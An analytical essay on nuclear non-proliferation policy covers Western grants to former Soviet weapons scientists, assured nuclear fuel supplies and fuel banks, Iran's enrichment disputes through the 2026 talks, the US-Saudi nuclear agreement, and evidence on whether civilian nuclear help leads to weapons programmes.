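When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the immediate worry was that weapons scientists would sell what they knew. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and some weapons scientists went months without pay. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), US Secretary of State James Baker and President Boris Yeltsin announced on 17 February 1992 that an International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow would pay these scientists to do civilian research. The centre opened in 1994, and by 2010 it had allocated $836 million from the United States, the European Union, Japan and other donors. A sister centre in Ukraine began funding projects in 1995.

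GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit by the investigative arm of the US Congress, explains how the grants worked. Scientists proposed projects, such as new cancer drugs or ways to clean up pollution, and their own governments had to approve the proposals before the donors saw them. American officials then checked each one for scientific merit and military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also tried to ensure that senior weapons scientists made up at least half of each team. The centres paid the scientists directly, at $20 to $22 a day tax-free, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

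By the end of 2000, American-funded projects had employed about 9,700 senior scientists. Estimates of the total number ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so the projects had reached between about an eighth and a third of them. They had not reached some of the most worrying scientists, because four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry had never submitted a proposal.

Most of the scientists worked on the projects part-time. Both centres defined full-time work as 220 days a year, but of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, 75% worked 100 days or fewer and only 207 worked 200 days or more. If each scientist worked the midpoint of their GAO band, the group did about as much work as 2,000 full-time employees. Auditors had no right to ask what the scientists did with the rest of their time, and the agreements did not bar them from working for their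 institutes on Russian nuclear weapons.

The donors mainly wanted to keep scientists from selling their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea, and a part-time grant may be enough for that. At $21 a day, 42 days of grant work paid as much as an average Russian earned in a working year of 220 days. A scientist could support a family on the grant and spend the remaining months on the old job. The grant gave the scientist much less reason to leave, but it did little to slow Russia's own weapons research, which would be a serious failure for a programme meant to crowd out weapons work.

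### Asking scientists whether they would leave

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tested whether Western grants made Russian scientists less willing to work for rogue states. Deborah Yarsike Ball worked on security at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber was a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. They surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied and failed, and 38% had never applied. Ball knew of no earlier systematic comparison between participants in American non-proliferation programmes and non-participants.

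About a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider working in a "rogue" state (Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea). *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball and Gerber's summary of a lecture Ball gave in 2004, puts the share at 12% among scientists with Western grants and 25% among those without. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, so simply having a grant does not explain the whole gap. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

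The 13-point gap is encouraging, but it probably overstates the grants' effect. Donors chose the better proposals, and scientists with good prospects or friends in the West were presumably more likely to apply. Such people might have had little interest in moving to North Korea anyway. The fairest comparison would be between grant winners and failed applicants, since both groups wanted Western money, but Ball's 25% figure combines failed applicants with people who never applied. Only about 70 applicants failed, so an estimate for them alone would have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

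The scientists may not have answered candidly either, because the State Department's programme for the science centres paid for the survey, and those hoping for another grant had a reason to sound loyal. Even if they were candid, scientists who would "consider" a job abroad might never look for one, and those who ruled it out might change their minds after losing a salary.

The survey also missed the people who knew most about nuclear weapons, because the Russian atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. Among the scientists it reached, those with experience of weapons-related research were as willing to leave as the others. This gives some reason to think that the missing group had similar attitudes, though nuclear weapons designers may have faced much tighter controls on travel.

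A question about moving abroad would also miss scientists who passed on knowledge at home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) called this "brain drain through training" and considered it a growing part of the threat. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A Western grant might reduce a lecturer's need for foreign students' fees, but the lecturer could easily accept the grant and still teach those students for the fees.

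There is little evidence of what scientists actually did. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, a Pentagon adviser estimated that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, wrote in a memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. His story shows that the danger was real before the grants began, but there is no count of similar approaches in later years to show whether they became rarer.

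### What the institutes did with the money

American auditors later found a different problem in a similar US Department of Energy programme, which paid some of its scientists through the two centres. The department said the programme had supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payment records for about 6,450 scientists on 97 projects and found that more than half had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 970 were born in 1970 or later and so were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

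Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told GAO auditors that the money helped them keep their facilities open and recruit and retain young scientists who might otherwise have emigrated to the West. At worst, the United States was helping weapons institutes replace their retiring experts. The State Department had foreseen this risk in its own programme, and its reviewers considered whether a grant might sustain an institute that would otherwise have cut back its research. GAO did not show that the young recruits worked on weapons, so the evidence does not prove diffusion.

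The jobs that were supposed to replace grants were also hard to confirm. The Energy Department claimed to have helped create 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs, but it relied on unchecked reports from companies and institutes. At one Russian institute with 350 reported jobs, officials said only 160 people had been employed, most of them part-time. A senior Russian atomic energy official told the auditors that the programme was no longer relevant because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk. The department disagreed that it needed to reassess the programme, which it had already extended to scientists in Iraq and Libya.

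Russia soon acted on that view of its own scientists. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the country to withdraw from the ISTC in August 2010, and The Moscow Times (2011) reported that the centre hoped to wind down 355 Russian projects, worth about $155 million, over several years. The Moscow office closed in July 2015 and the secretariat moved to Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement Establishing the International Science*. The centre still exists and has a worldwide remit, but it lost access to Russia, which had most of the scientists it was founded to employ.

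The Ukrainian centre lost its American funding after President Trump ordered the United States in January 2026 to leave it and 65 other international organisations. Four months earlier, American representatives had attended a board meeting that approved $16.2 million in funding for 2025. By 2026 the centre had allocated more than $470 million to nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026). The European Union is still a donor. The war with Russia had already displaced many Ukrainian researchers when the United States withdrew, so more of them were likely to need work from the centre.

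## Assured nuclear fuel and the decision to enrich uranium

In the 1960s few countries had a commercial reason to enrich uranium, because the United States would do it for less. It had built three large plants in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio to make bomb material. After it stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964, the plants had a lot of spare capacity, which the US Atomic Energy Commission sold to power companies at home and abroad.

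The industry measures enrichment effort in separative work units, and a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs roughly 100,000 of them a year. In the early 1970s the commission charged less than $40 each, so a year's enrichment cost under $4 million. The American plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and is economical only on a huge scale. A new plant would have cost billions of dollars and used as much electricity as two or three large reactors produce. A country with a handful of reactors could not match the American price.

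Until 1970, only the five countries with nuclear weapons had large enrichment plants. Cheap American fuel helps explain this, but so do the secrecy and difficulty of the technology. The low price also made buyers dependent on a single seller.

### The closed order book and the European plants

In July 1974 the commission stopped taking enrichment orders. Power companies had rushed to order reactors after the 1973 oil crisis, and the commission's plants had no capacity left to sell for years ahead. It also declared some signed contracts with foreign customers conditional, including contracts for Brazilian reactors, although these customers had done nothing to provoke a cutoff.

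The two big European enrichment ventures both predate the closure, so it did not cause them. On 4 March 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty at Almelo that led to Urenco, their joint enrichment company. France set up Eurodif with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden in 1973.

The motives for both were mainly commercial. Forecasts showed demand for enrichment growing several times over, and the Urenco partners had a promising technology in the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 gathers near the wall. Centrifuges need far less electricity than diffusion, and a plant can start small. The Europeans also wanted a secure supply that did not depend on the United States. Wanting bombs was much less of a motive, since Britain and France already had bombs and military enrichment plants, and West Germany accepted joint control partly to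 reassure its neighbours. The events of 1974 helped the new companies find customers and made it harder for American officials to tell other governments that they didn't need a plant.

The expected shortage never came. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors, and by the early 1980s the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed.

Having more suppliers made a cutoff less dangerous for buyers, but it also created more places from which designs could leak. In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent 16 days at Almelo translating German centrifuge documents. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a list of companies that made the parts, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bomb. By 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the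 Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, it was clear that Khan had also sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Urenco had offered Pakistan nothing, so the theft is little evidence of how fuel offers affect the countries that receive them. But it shows that enrichment technology can spread from the suppliers even when only a few trusted countries enrich uranium.

### Tarapur

India's Tarapur power station, north of Bombay, ran on American fuel. General Electric built its two reactors, which started up in 1969. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States would supply enriched uranium for the reactors for thirty years, and India would use only that uranium in them.

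In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978. After a grace period of about two years, the Act barred nuclear exports to states outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear plants. It applied to existing agreements as well as new ones. India accepted safeguards at Tarapur but not at every other plant, so it stood to lose its fuel.

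President Carter overrode his own regulators to send further shipments of nuclear fuel to India's Tarapur plant in 1978 and 1980. The Senate allowed the second by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would take over the supply. China and Russia later sold fuel for Tarapur too.

Indian officials saw this as a breach of contract. Many in Congress thought India had broken faith first, by using a peaceful reactor for a bomb. Both complaints have some merit, and they point to a problem with any assured supply. A supplier that keeps delivering after a customer tests a bomb gives up one of the penalties for testing, but stopping, especially under a law passed after the contract, gives its other customers reason to worry. The 1978 Act also required the president to seek an international authority that would guarantee fuel to states in good standing, so Congress was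 trying to make supply more conditional and more reliable at once.

India responded to the cutoff by finding other sellers rather than building a large commercial enrichment plant. Most of its other reactors run on natural uranium, which its planners had favoured before the cutoff, partly to avoid depending on imported enriched fuel. However, reactors of that type are also good at making plutonium.

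Argentina is a better example of a cutoff leading to enrichment. In 1983 it revealed that it had secretly built a diffusion plant, and its officials said they had begun the project after the 1978 Act interrupted American fuel for its research reactors. The timing is consistent with their account, but the military government was also competing with Brazil and had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

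### Brazil

American officials had turned down Brazil's requests for enrichment technology before 1974, and the closure then put its fuel supply in doubt. In June 1975 Brazil signed a deal with West Germany for between two and eight reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. It was the first sale to cover the whole process of making and reprocessing fuel. Cleary values the deal at $2 billion to $8 billion, depending on the number of reactors, and says West Germany would also get 20% of the uranium ore recovered in Brazil. The CIA concluded that Brazil had chosen West Germany mainly because it was willing to provide enrichment.

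The Ford administration disliked the deal but would not risk its relationship with an important ally to stop it. Ford and Kissinger left it off the agenda at several meetings with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt in 1975, but they obtained safeguards that covered any Brazilian plant using German know-how, and a role for German staff in running the enrichment project. Carter tried harder to stop the deal, sending Vice-President Walter Mondale to Bonn early in 1977, but Schmidt went ahead.

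The German "jet nozzle" process, which forced uranium gas around a tight curve at high speed to separate the isotopes, had never worked commercially and proved a disappointment. Brazil also needed less electricity than its generals had forecast. The reprocessing plant stalled, and only one of the German reactors has started up, in 2000.

Meanwhile, the Brazilian armed forces had begun a secret parallel programme. From about 1979 the navy developed its own centrifuges outside international safeguards, and in 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil could enrich uranium. The air force had drilled a deep shaft in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test, and President Fernando Collor ceremonially closed it in 1990. Brazil and Argentina agreed to inspect each other's plants in 1991, and Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998. Brazil still enriches uranium for its power stations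 with centrifuges that the navy developed.

Brazil had wanted the technology before the 1974 closure put its fuel supply in doubt, so the closure does not fully explain its decision to enrich uranium. Its government valued the prestige and independence of making fuel, and Cleary describes the German deal as a chance to "leapfrog" Argentina, which was ahead. A reliable American contract might have delayed Brazil or removed one of its arguments for enrichment. It would probably not have satisfied the military, which built centrifuges even after Brazil had a foreign supplier for the whole fuel process. The safeguards on German know-how may even have given the navy a reason to use a different technology.

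### Fuel reserves

Interest in guaranteed fuel revived after the discovery of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002 and of Khan's sales. The Congressional Research Service lists eight initiatives between 2003 and 2007 and notes that most were variations on ideas at least thirty years old. The initiatives led to three reserves of low-enriched uranium.

| Reserve | Available since | Size when established | Who decides on release |
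|---|---|---|---|
| Russian reserve at Angarsk, Siberia | 2010 | 120 tonnes | IAEA director general, under an agreement with Russia |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | 2011 | About 230 tonnes | US Department of Energy |
| IAEA bank at Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan | 2019 | 90 tonnes | IAEA director general |

The Russian reserve is for states without nuclear weapons that have safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work and lose their supply for political reasons. The IAEA's director general decides whether a request qualifies and asks Russia to release the uranium, which the customer buys at the market price. The American reserve, which came from surplus weapons uranium, is for domestic and foreign customers whose supply has failed and who cannot replace it on the market. Foreign customers need a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, so the reserve offers them little protection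 if their supply is cut off by a dispute with the United States.

The IAEA bank has the strictest conditions for releasing fuel. A state's supply must have been disrupted in exceptional circumstances, and it must be unable to get fuel from the market, from another government or by any other means. It must also have comprehensive safeguards and pay in advance. The agency must not have found that the state diverted material, and its board must not have a compliance issue about the state before it. Donors gave $150 million for the bank. A third came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett, and the rest came from the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan.

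No state is known to have drawn on any of the three during a cutoff. This does not prove they failed, because insurance can change behaviour without anyone making a claim. The reserves are small, though. A large reactor uses about 25 tonnes of fuel a year, so the IAEA bank could run one reactor for three or four years, or ten reactors for about four months. The bank's uranium is stored as a chemical compound that a factory must turn into fuel assemblies, which differ between reactor designs, so a state that had lost its only fuel manufacturer would still need to find another.

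At Russia's International Uranium Enrichment Centre, also at Angarsk, member states instead buy shares, which give them a claim on enrichment services but no access to the technology. Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine each took 10%. The arrangement meant that Ukraine relied on Russia, which later invaded it. Ukraine stopped buying Russian fuel in 2022 and turned to the American company Westinghouse, which had already spent years adapting its fuel to Ukraine's Soviet-designed reactors. Ukraine made the switch without a fuel bank or its own enrichment plant.

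Ukraine's experience supports Cleary's 2012 objection that a multinational plant or fuel bank offered little that buyers lacked, because uranium fuel was already plentiful and most countries could buy it easily. But an open market is least useful to a state that has quarrelled with several suppliers at once, which is when it is most likely to build its own enrichment plant. Such a state may also be in dispute with the IAEA, which would close the fuel bank to it. Iran has been in that position for much of the past twenty years.

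Developing countries also objected that accepting guaranteed fuel might cost them the right to make their own. In 2004 the United States proposed to guarantee fuel for states that gave up enrichment and reprocessing, while existing producers kept their plants. By 2007 it no longer demanded that states explicitly renounce these activities. Eight countries, including Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and South Africa, still opposed the Russian reserve when the IAEA's board approved it in 2009. The board approved the IAEA bank a year later with no votes against and six abstentions. The bank's rules leave members' rights intact, which made it acceptable but also means that a state can request emergency fuel while building an enrichment plant.

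### Iran from the Shah to Bushehr

Iran has received offers of foreign nuclear help under two very different governments. The Shah's negotiators rejected multinational reprocessing in October 1975. The American ambassador, Richard Helms, reported that they resented it as a way to impose international control and thought it "ridiculous" in the Middle East. They said it might work in a region as integrated as Western Europe, but they could not see Iran running a plant with its neighbours.

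Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, worried instead that if Iran expelled its foreign partner, the partner might not protest for fear of harming other interests. In 1976 American negotiators therefore proposed to buy back the spent fuel and replace it with fresh fuel, so that Iran would have nothing to reprocess. Iran refused that as well. Its chief negotiator, Ahmad Etemad, gave up national reprocessing only after Carter took office promising a harder line. In August 1978 the two sides initialled an agreement that ruled out reprocessing American fuel in Iran, but the revolution came before anyone signed it. Etemad's concession is weaker evidence of restraint than it might seem, because Iran was also planning a nuclear centre at Isfahan. Cleary notes that American scientists were growing suspicious of the centre, which was in theory large enough to make weapons-grade plutonium.

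The Shah also tried to secure enriched uranium by buying part of a supplier. Iran took over Sweden's 10% share in Eurodif in 1975 and lent $1 billion towards its plant in southern France. The revolutionary government cancelled most of the nuclear programme in 1979 and stopped its payments. When it later asked for uranium, France refused, saying the contract had lapsed. The two countries settled the financial dispute in 1991, but Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that foreign promises are worthless. They usually leave out their own government's cancellation, but the stake did fail to guarantee Iran a supply of fuel.

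Iran has received foreign fuel for its nuclear power station at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf. A German company began building the station in 1975 and abandoned it after the revolution, and Russia agreed in 1995 to finish it. Under a 2005 contract, Russia supplies the fuel and takes back the spent fuel, which denies Iran the plutonium in it. The first load arrived in the winter of 2007–08, after months of delay that Russia blamed on late payments. President George W. Bush said that with Russian fuel, Iran had no need to enrich uranium.

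Iran continued enriching at Natanz anyway. Around the end of 2013 it was running about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges there, each producing at most one separative work unit a year. Bushehr, Iran's only power reactor, needs about 100,000 units a year, so Natanz could have met less than a tenth of its demand and made little economic sense compared with the Russian contract. But about 5,000 units are enough to turn natural uranium into the material for one bomb, so a plant far too small to fuel a power reactor can still be large enough for weapons.

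Iran replied that every industry starts small and that it planned many more reactors. This is harder to believe because it built Natanz in secret. The IAEA also concluded in 2015 that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. Bushehr is a clear case of hedging, which Iran's bad experience with suppliers can only partly explain.

### The fuel swap and the consortium

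In 2009 Iran was running short of fuel for the Tehran research reactor, which needs uranium enriched to almost 20%. The United States, France and Russia proposed a swap. Iran would send abroad 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium, most of its stock at the time. Russia would enrich it further, and France would make it into reactor fuel. Iran would get the fuel it said it needed, and would have too little uranium left for a bomb until it made more.

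Iranian negotiators accepted the plan in principle that October, but the government then insisted on handing over its uranium only when the fuel arrived. The Western powers refused, because Iran would have kept its stock in the meantime. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20% itself, saying it needed the fuel for its research reactor.

Brazil and Turkey revived the swap in May 2010. Iran agreed to deposit 1,200 kg of uranium in Turkey and wait up to a year for the fuel. Iran already had about twice that much uranium, so the deal would have removed only half, and it planned to keep enriching to 20%. The United States rejected the deal and won new UN sanctions the next month, with Brazil and Turkey voting against them. Two years later, Iran was loading the reactor with fuel it had made itself.

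Neither side would risk delivering first, and each could blame the other for the failure. The episode also gave Iran a civilian reason to enrich uranium to 20%, which it had not done before. A small amount of research fuel, delivered early and without conditions, would have removed that reason, although Iran might have found another.

The 2015 nuclear agreement instead let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67% and keep a small stockpile. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran gradually went well beyond those limits.

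In the spring of 2025, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium in which Iran might enrich uranium with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other neighbours. They could not agree on a site for the plant, because the Americans wanted enrichment in Iran to end and Iran insisted on keeping it there. Location matters because a host country can expel its partners, as Kissinger had feared fifty years earlier. The Israeli and American strikes that June cut the talks short.

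### The 2026 talks

The idea of a consortium came up again before the war of 2026. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that an Iranian official had suggested Iran might join one, send half of its most highly enriched uranium abroad and dilute the rest if the United States recognised its right to enrich and lifted sanctions. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 20 February that the Americans had not asked for zero enrichment in that week's talks (Reuters, *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says*, 2026).

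Six days later in Geneva, Iran offered to pause most enrichment for three to five years, according to a source quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It would continue enriching to 1.5% for a research reactor in Tehran, and the consortium would take over normal enrichment after the pause. Witkoff says the Americans wanted a ten-year halt and would have provided free fuel. If both accounts are right, Iran's desire for an agreed route back to enrichment was a bigger obstacle than the length of the pause.

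The evidence for the free fuel comes largely from one side. A senior American official told reporters on 28 February, as the war began, that Iran had met many offers of a civilian programme with "games and tricks" (L'Orient Today, *US accuses Iran of 'games and tricks' in nuclear talks*, 2026). The report of that briefing does not mention free fuel, which appears in Witkoff's account the following month. Witkoff may have just given more detail, but without a published text it is hard to know how firm the offer was or how long it would have lasted.

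The June memorandum dealt with uranium that Iran already had. *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (AP, 2026) reports that, according to American officials, Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. By late August, the head of the IAEA was warning that Iran still had "many capabilities" and was blocking inspections (Gardenswartz, *Nuclear watchdog chief warns Iran maintains 'many capabilities'*, 2026).

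Energy Secretary Wright said on 6 September that there might never be a nuclear agreement, according to ABC News' *Energy Secretary says 'there may not be' a nuclear agreement with Iran* (2026). A week later he renewed the fuel offer in an interview with Bloomberg. He added that the United States preferred a negotiated settlement but was ready to fight, according to Vesti.az's *В США заявили о возможности обеспечивать Иран ядерным топливом* (2026). His offer was thus an opening position with few public details.

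The promise would also be hard to keep on a large scale. The Arms Control Association (2026) notes that the United States has very little civilian enrichment capacity and struggles to meet its own needs, and that American law will end imports of Russian reactor fuel after 2028. A research reactor needs only a little uranium, but a country with a fleet of power stations would compete with American utilities for a scarce supply, as foreign customers did in 1974.

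Iran and the United States had no agreement at the start of December 2026. Iran had sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands, including an end to sanctions, the release of frozen assets and war reparations, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). Washington wanted nuclear issues included in any first round of talks. Higashi (2026) writes in *An Iran-US deal is still possible* that the United States prefers to settle everything at once, while Iran prefers to go step by step. Iran's security chief still ruled out sending enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 6 December, Xinhua quoted Araghchi as saying that Iran did not trust the United States but was prepared to negotiate, and that confidence-building measures might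 be enough to start technical discussions.

After two wars in nine months, both begun during talks, Iran has much more reason to fear a fuel cutoff or an attack than it did in 2009, and free fuel does not reduce those fears.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates accepted the offer that Iran has refused. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up both enrichment and reprocessing, terms that American officials later called the "Gold Standard". It then built the Barakah power station with South Korean help, as PBS notes, and all four reactors were running by 2024. The Emirates guarded against a fuel cutoff by signing contracts with several uranium and enrichment companies in different countries, and gave $10 million towards the IAEA fuel bank.

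The United Arab Emirates is probably the best example of a state that runs a large nuclear power programme on bought fuel after formally renouncing enrichment. It is less certain how much the offer of assured fuel affected that decision. The Emirates had announced in 2008, before signing its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, that it would not enrich uranium. It had no enrichment plant to give up, and it relied on the United States for protection. It seems to have renounced enrichment to reassure other countries and get its reactors quickly. The offer may therefore have made restraint worthwhile for a government already inclined towards it.

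Saudi Arabia would not accept the same terms. Its energy minister said in 2023 that the country planned to develop the entire fuel cycle, although the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency had described some of its uranium deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. Talks with Washington stalled for more than a decade over enrichment and inspections.

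In July 2026, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement that the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes as the legal basis for a decades-long partnership worth billions of dollars. The agreement would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, says the two countries would first have to study enrichment for two years and then agree in writing before it could begin. It says a plant using American technology could enrich to 5%, or up to 20% after a further study. Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run without giving Saudis access to the centrifuges. They also say that if the study recommended against such a plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment by itself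 or with another supplier after ten years. Two side letters that may contain these terms are still secret.

The agreement does not require the Additional Protocol, under which IAEA inspectors can visit undeclared sites and workshops that hold no nuclear material. A separate safeguards agreement covers only places where the two countries work together. It should help detect diversion of material from those places, but would do little to find a secret plant elsewhere.

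Supporters argue that if America refuses, Russia or China will help Saudi Arabia with fewer conditions. The association replies that neither has supplied enrichment technology, and that Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel because this is more profitable. That is a good reason to doubt that Russia would rush to sell an enrichment plant, though West Germany's deal with Brazil shows that a supplier may include one to win a reactor contract. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) favours approving the agreement and limiting the dangers.

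Saudi Arabia would gain less knowledge from a black-box plant than from a national one, and American staff would probably notice an attempt to make bomb material. But Saudi Arabia could seize the plant in a crisis, and some knowledge might leak during the joint study. The plant would also bring the dangerous capability much closer than supplying fuel alone would. It makes sense as a restraint only if Saudi Arabia would otherwise build its own plant fairly soon, and at present the country has no means of producing bomb material.

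Congress had not blocked the agreement by early December. Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced a resolution against it on 15 October, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). On 30 November the Arms Control Association, which was urging senators to reject the deal, expected a vote within days. Senators expected it by 13 December, according to Dunya News' *US senators expect vote after midterms on Trump's nuclear power pact* (2026). The House would also have to pass the resolution, and President Trump could veto it. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later in December, though the next Congress could still make it hard to carry out.

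The United Arab Emirates' 2009 nuclear agreement with the US allows it to ask for new terms if the US gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal. An American enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia could therefore lead the Emirates to seek to renegotiate its pledge not to enrich uranium, which is the clearest in the region.

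## How civilian nuclear help can spread the means to build weapons

Opponents of the Saudi agreement fear that it could spread the means to build weapons. Civilian help can train people who later work on bombs, and it can supply materials or equipment that a weapons programme also needs. It can build up an institution that lobbies for further nuclear work, and perhaps for a bomb. It can also give a government a peaceful explanation for a plant that would otherwise look suspicious. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, describes much the same pathways but thinks that the political effects of civilian programmes largely offset the risks.

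In the make-or-buy model, trained people and equipment lower C, the cost of building the dangerous capability. A successful lobby raises W, the value the government puts on that capability. Cover lowers S, the expected penalty, because it makes sanctions or an attack harder for other governments to justify. Miller points out that these pathways should matter at different stages. A lower C should make a state more likely both to start a weapons programme and to complete it. Lobbying should mainly affect the decision to start, while cover should mainly affect the chance of finishing.

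Training is the hardest pathway to trace, and although a supplier can stop sending fuel, it can't take back what people have learnt. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Fuhrmann gives two examples of civilian training that later helped a bomb programme: South African scientists who trained with the United States, and North Koreans who trained with the Soviet Union.

### CIRUS and India's 1974 test

India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974 involved all of these pathways. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply a research reactor, CIRUS, which started up near Bombay in 1960. The United States supplied the heavy water, which allowed the reactor to run on natural uranium. India could make that fuel itself, so neither supplier could stop the reactor by withholding fuel. India promised to use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for IAEA inspections.

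India built a reprocessing plant at Trombay in the early 1960s to separate plutonium. It used a method that the United States had made public and drawings from an American engineering firm. More than 1,000 Indian scientists and engineers trained at American nuclear centres between 1955 and 1974.

India's Atomic Energy Commission, which the physicist Homi Bhabha had built up with much foreign help, lobbied for nuclear explosives. A few days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, Bhabha said on national radio that such explosives were cheap, citing American estimates for explosives meant for civil engineering. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, had opposed a bomb but soon allowed preliminary work on a "peaceful" nuclear explosive. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Miller quotes, argues that a bomb is likely to serve the "bureaucratic or political interests" of some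 people in a state, whether or not it serves the nation.

India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its promise to Canada. Canada disagreed and broke off nuclear cooperation. India's argument was less strange then than it seems now, because the United States and the Soviet Union were both experimenting with nuclear explosions for excavation and gas production.

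The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from the CIRUS reactor, so the link between civilian help and a nuclear explosion is much more direct than in India's missile programme. India's motive came from China rather than from the reactor. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and had the bomb two years later. Indian engineers could probably have built a suitable reactor themselves in time, as they did in the 1980s, and any estimate of how many years CIRUS saved them is still a guess.

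### The Tehran reactor after the revolution

The United States helped Iran's civilian nuclear programme from 1957 to 1979. It supplied the Tehran research reactor, fuel for the reactor, and hot cells, which are shielded chambers where operators handle radioactive material by remote control. Iran still had the equipment after the alliance that had motivated this help ended in 1979. According to Fuhrmann, from 1988 to 1992 Iran secretly experimented with separating plutonium from fuel pellets irradiated in the reactor.

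This case is more worrying than India's in that Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards, yet Iran did not admit to the experiments until 2003. The experiments yielded only milligrams of plutonium, though, and a bomb takes kilograms. Iran gained some practice from them, but its main route to bomb material was enrichment.

The reactor may have been more useful as cover for enrichment. More than forty years after it started up, Iran gave the reactor's need for fuel as the civilian reason for enriching uranium to 20%.

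### Counting cooperation agreements

India and Iran show how civilian nuclear help can spread the means to build weapons, but not how often it does, since researchers tend to study countries where something went wrong. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) therefore compiled a dataset of more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one state promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. It tested whether countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme, and whether they were more likely to acquire a bomb.

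Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build weapons, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research and power reactors, which suppliers often regard as innocuous, increased the likelihood of a weapons programme. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

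His later book reached a similar result for 1945 to 2000. As states accumulated civilian help, they became much more likely to want nuclear weapons and to build them, particularly if an international crisis followed. This fits the make-or-buy model, in which help may have no visible effect until a new threat appears. India, for example, already had CIRUS when China became a nuclear power, and Indian leaders then took up the idea of a nuclear explosive.

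Nuclear weapons programmes are rare, so even if civilian help greatly increases the risk of one, most recipients will not start one. The data Miller uses for 1954 to 2000 include 15 decisions to pursue nuclear weapons in about 6,200 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), or roughly one per 400 country-years. If civilian help doubled that rate, a recipient's chance of starting a programme would still be under half a percent a year.

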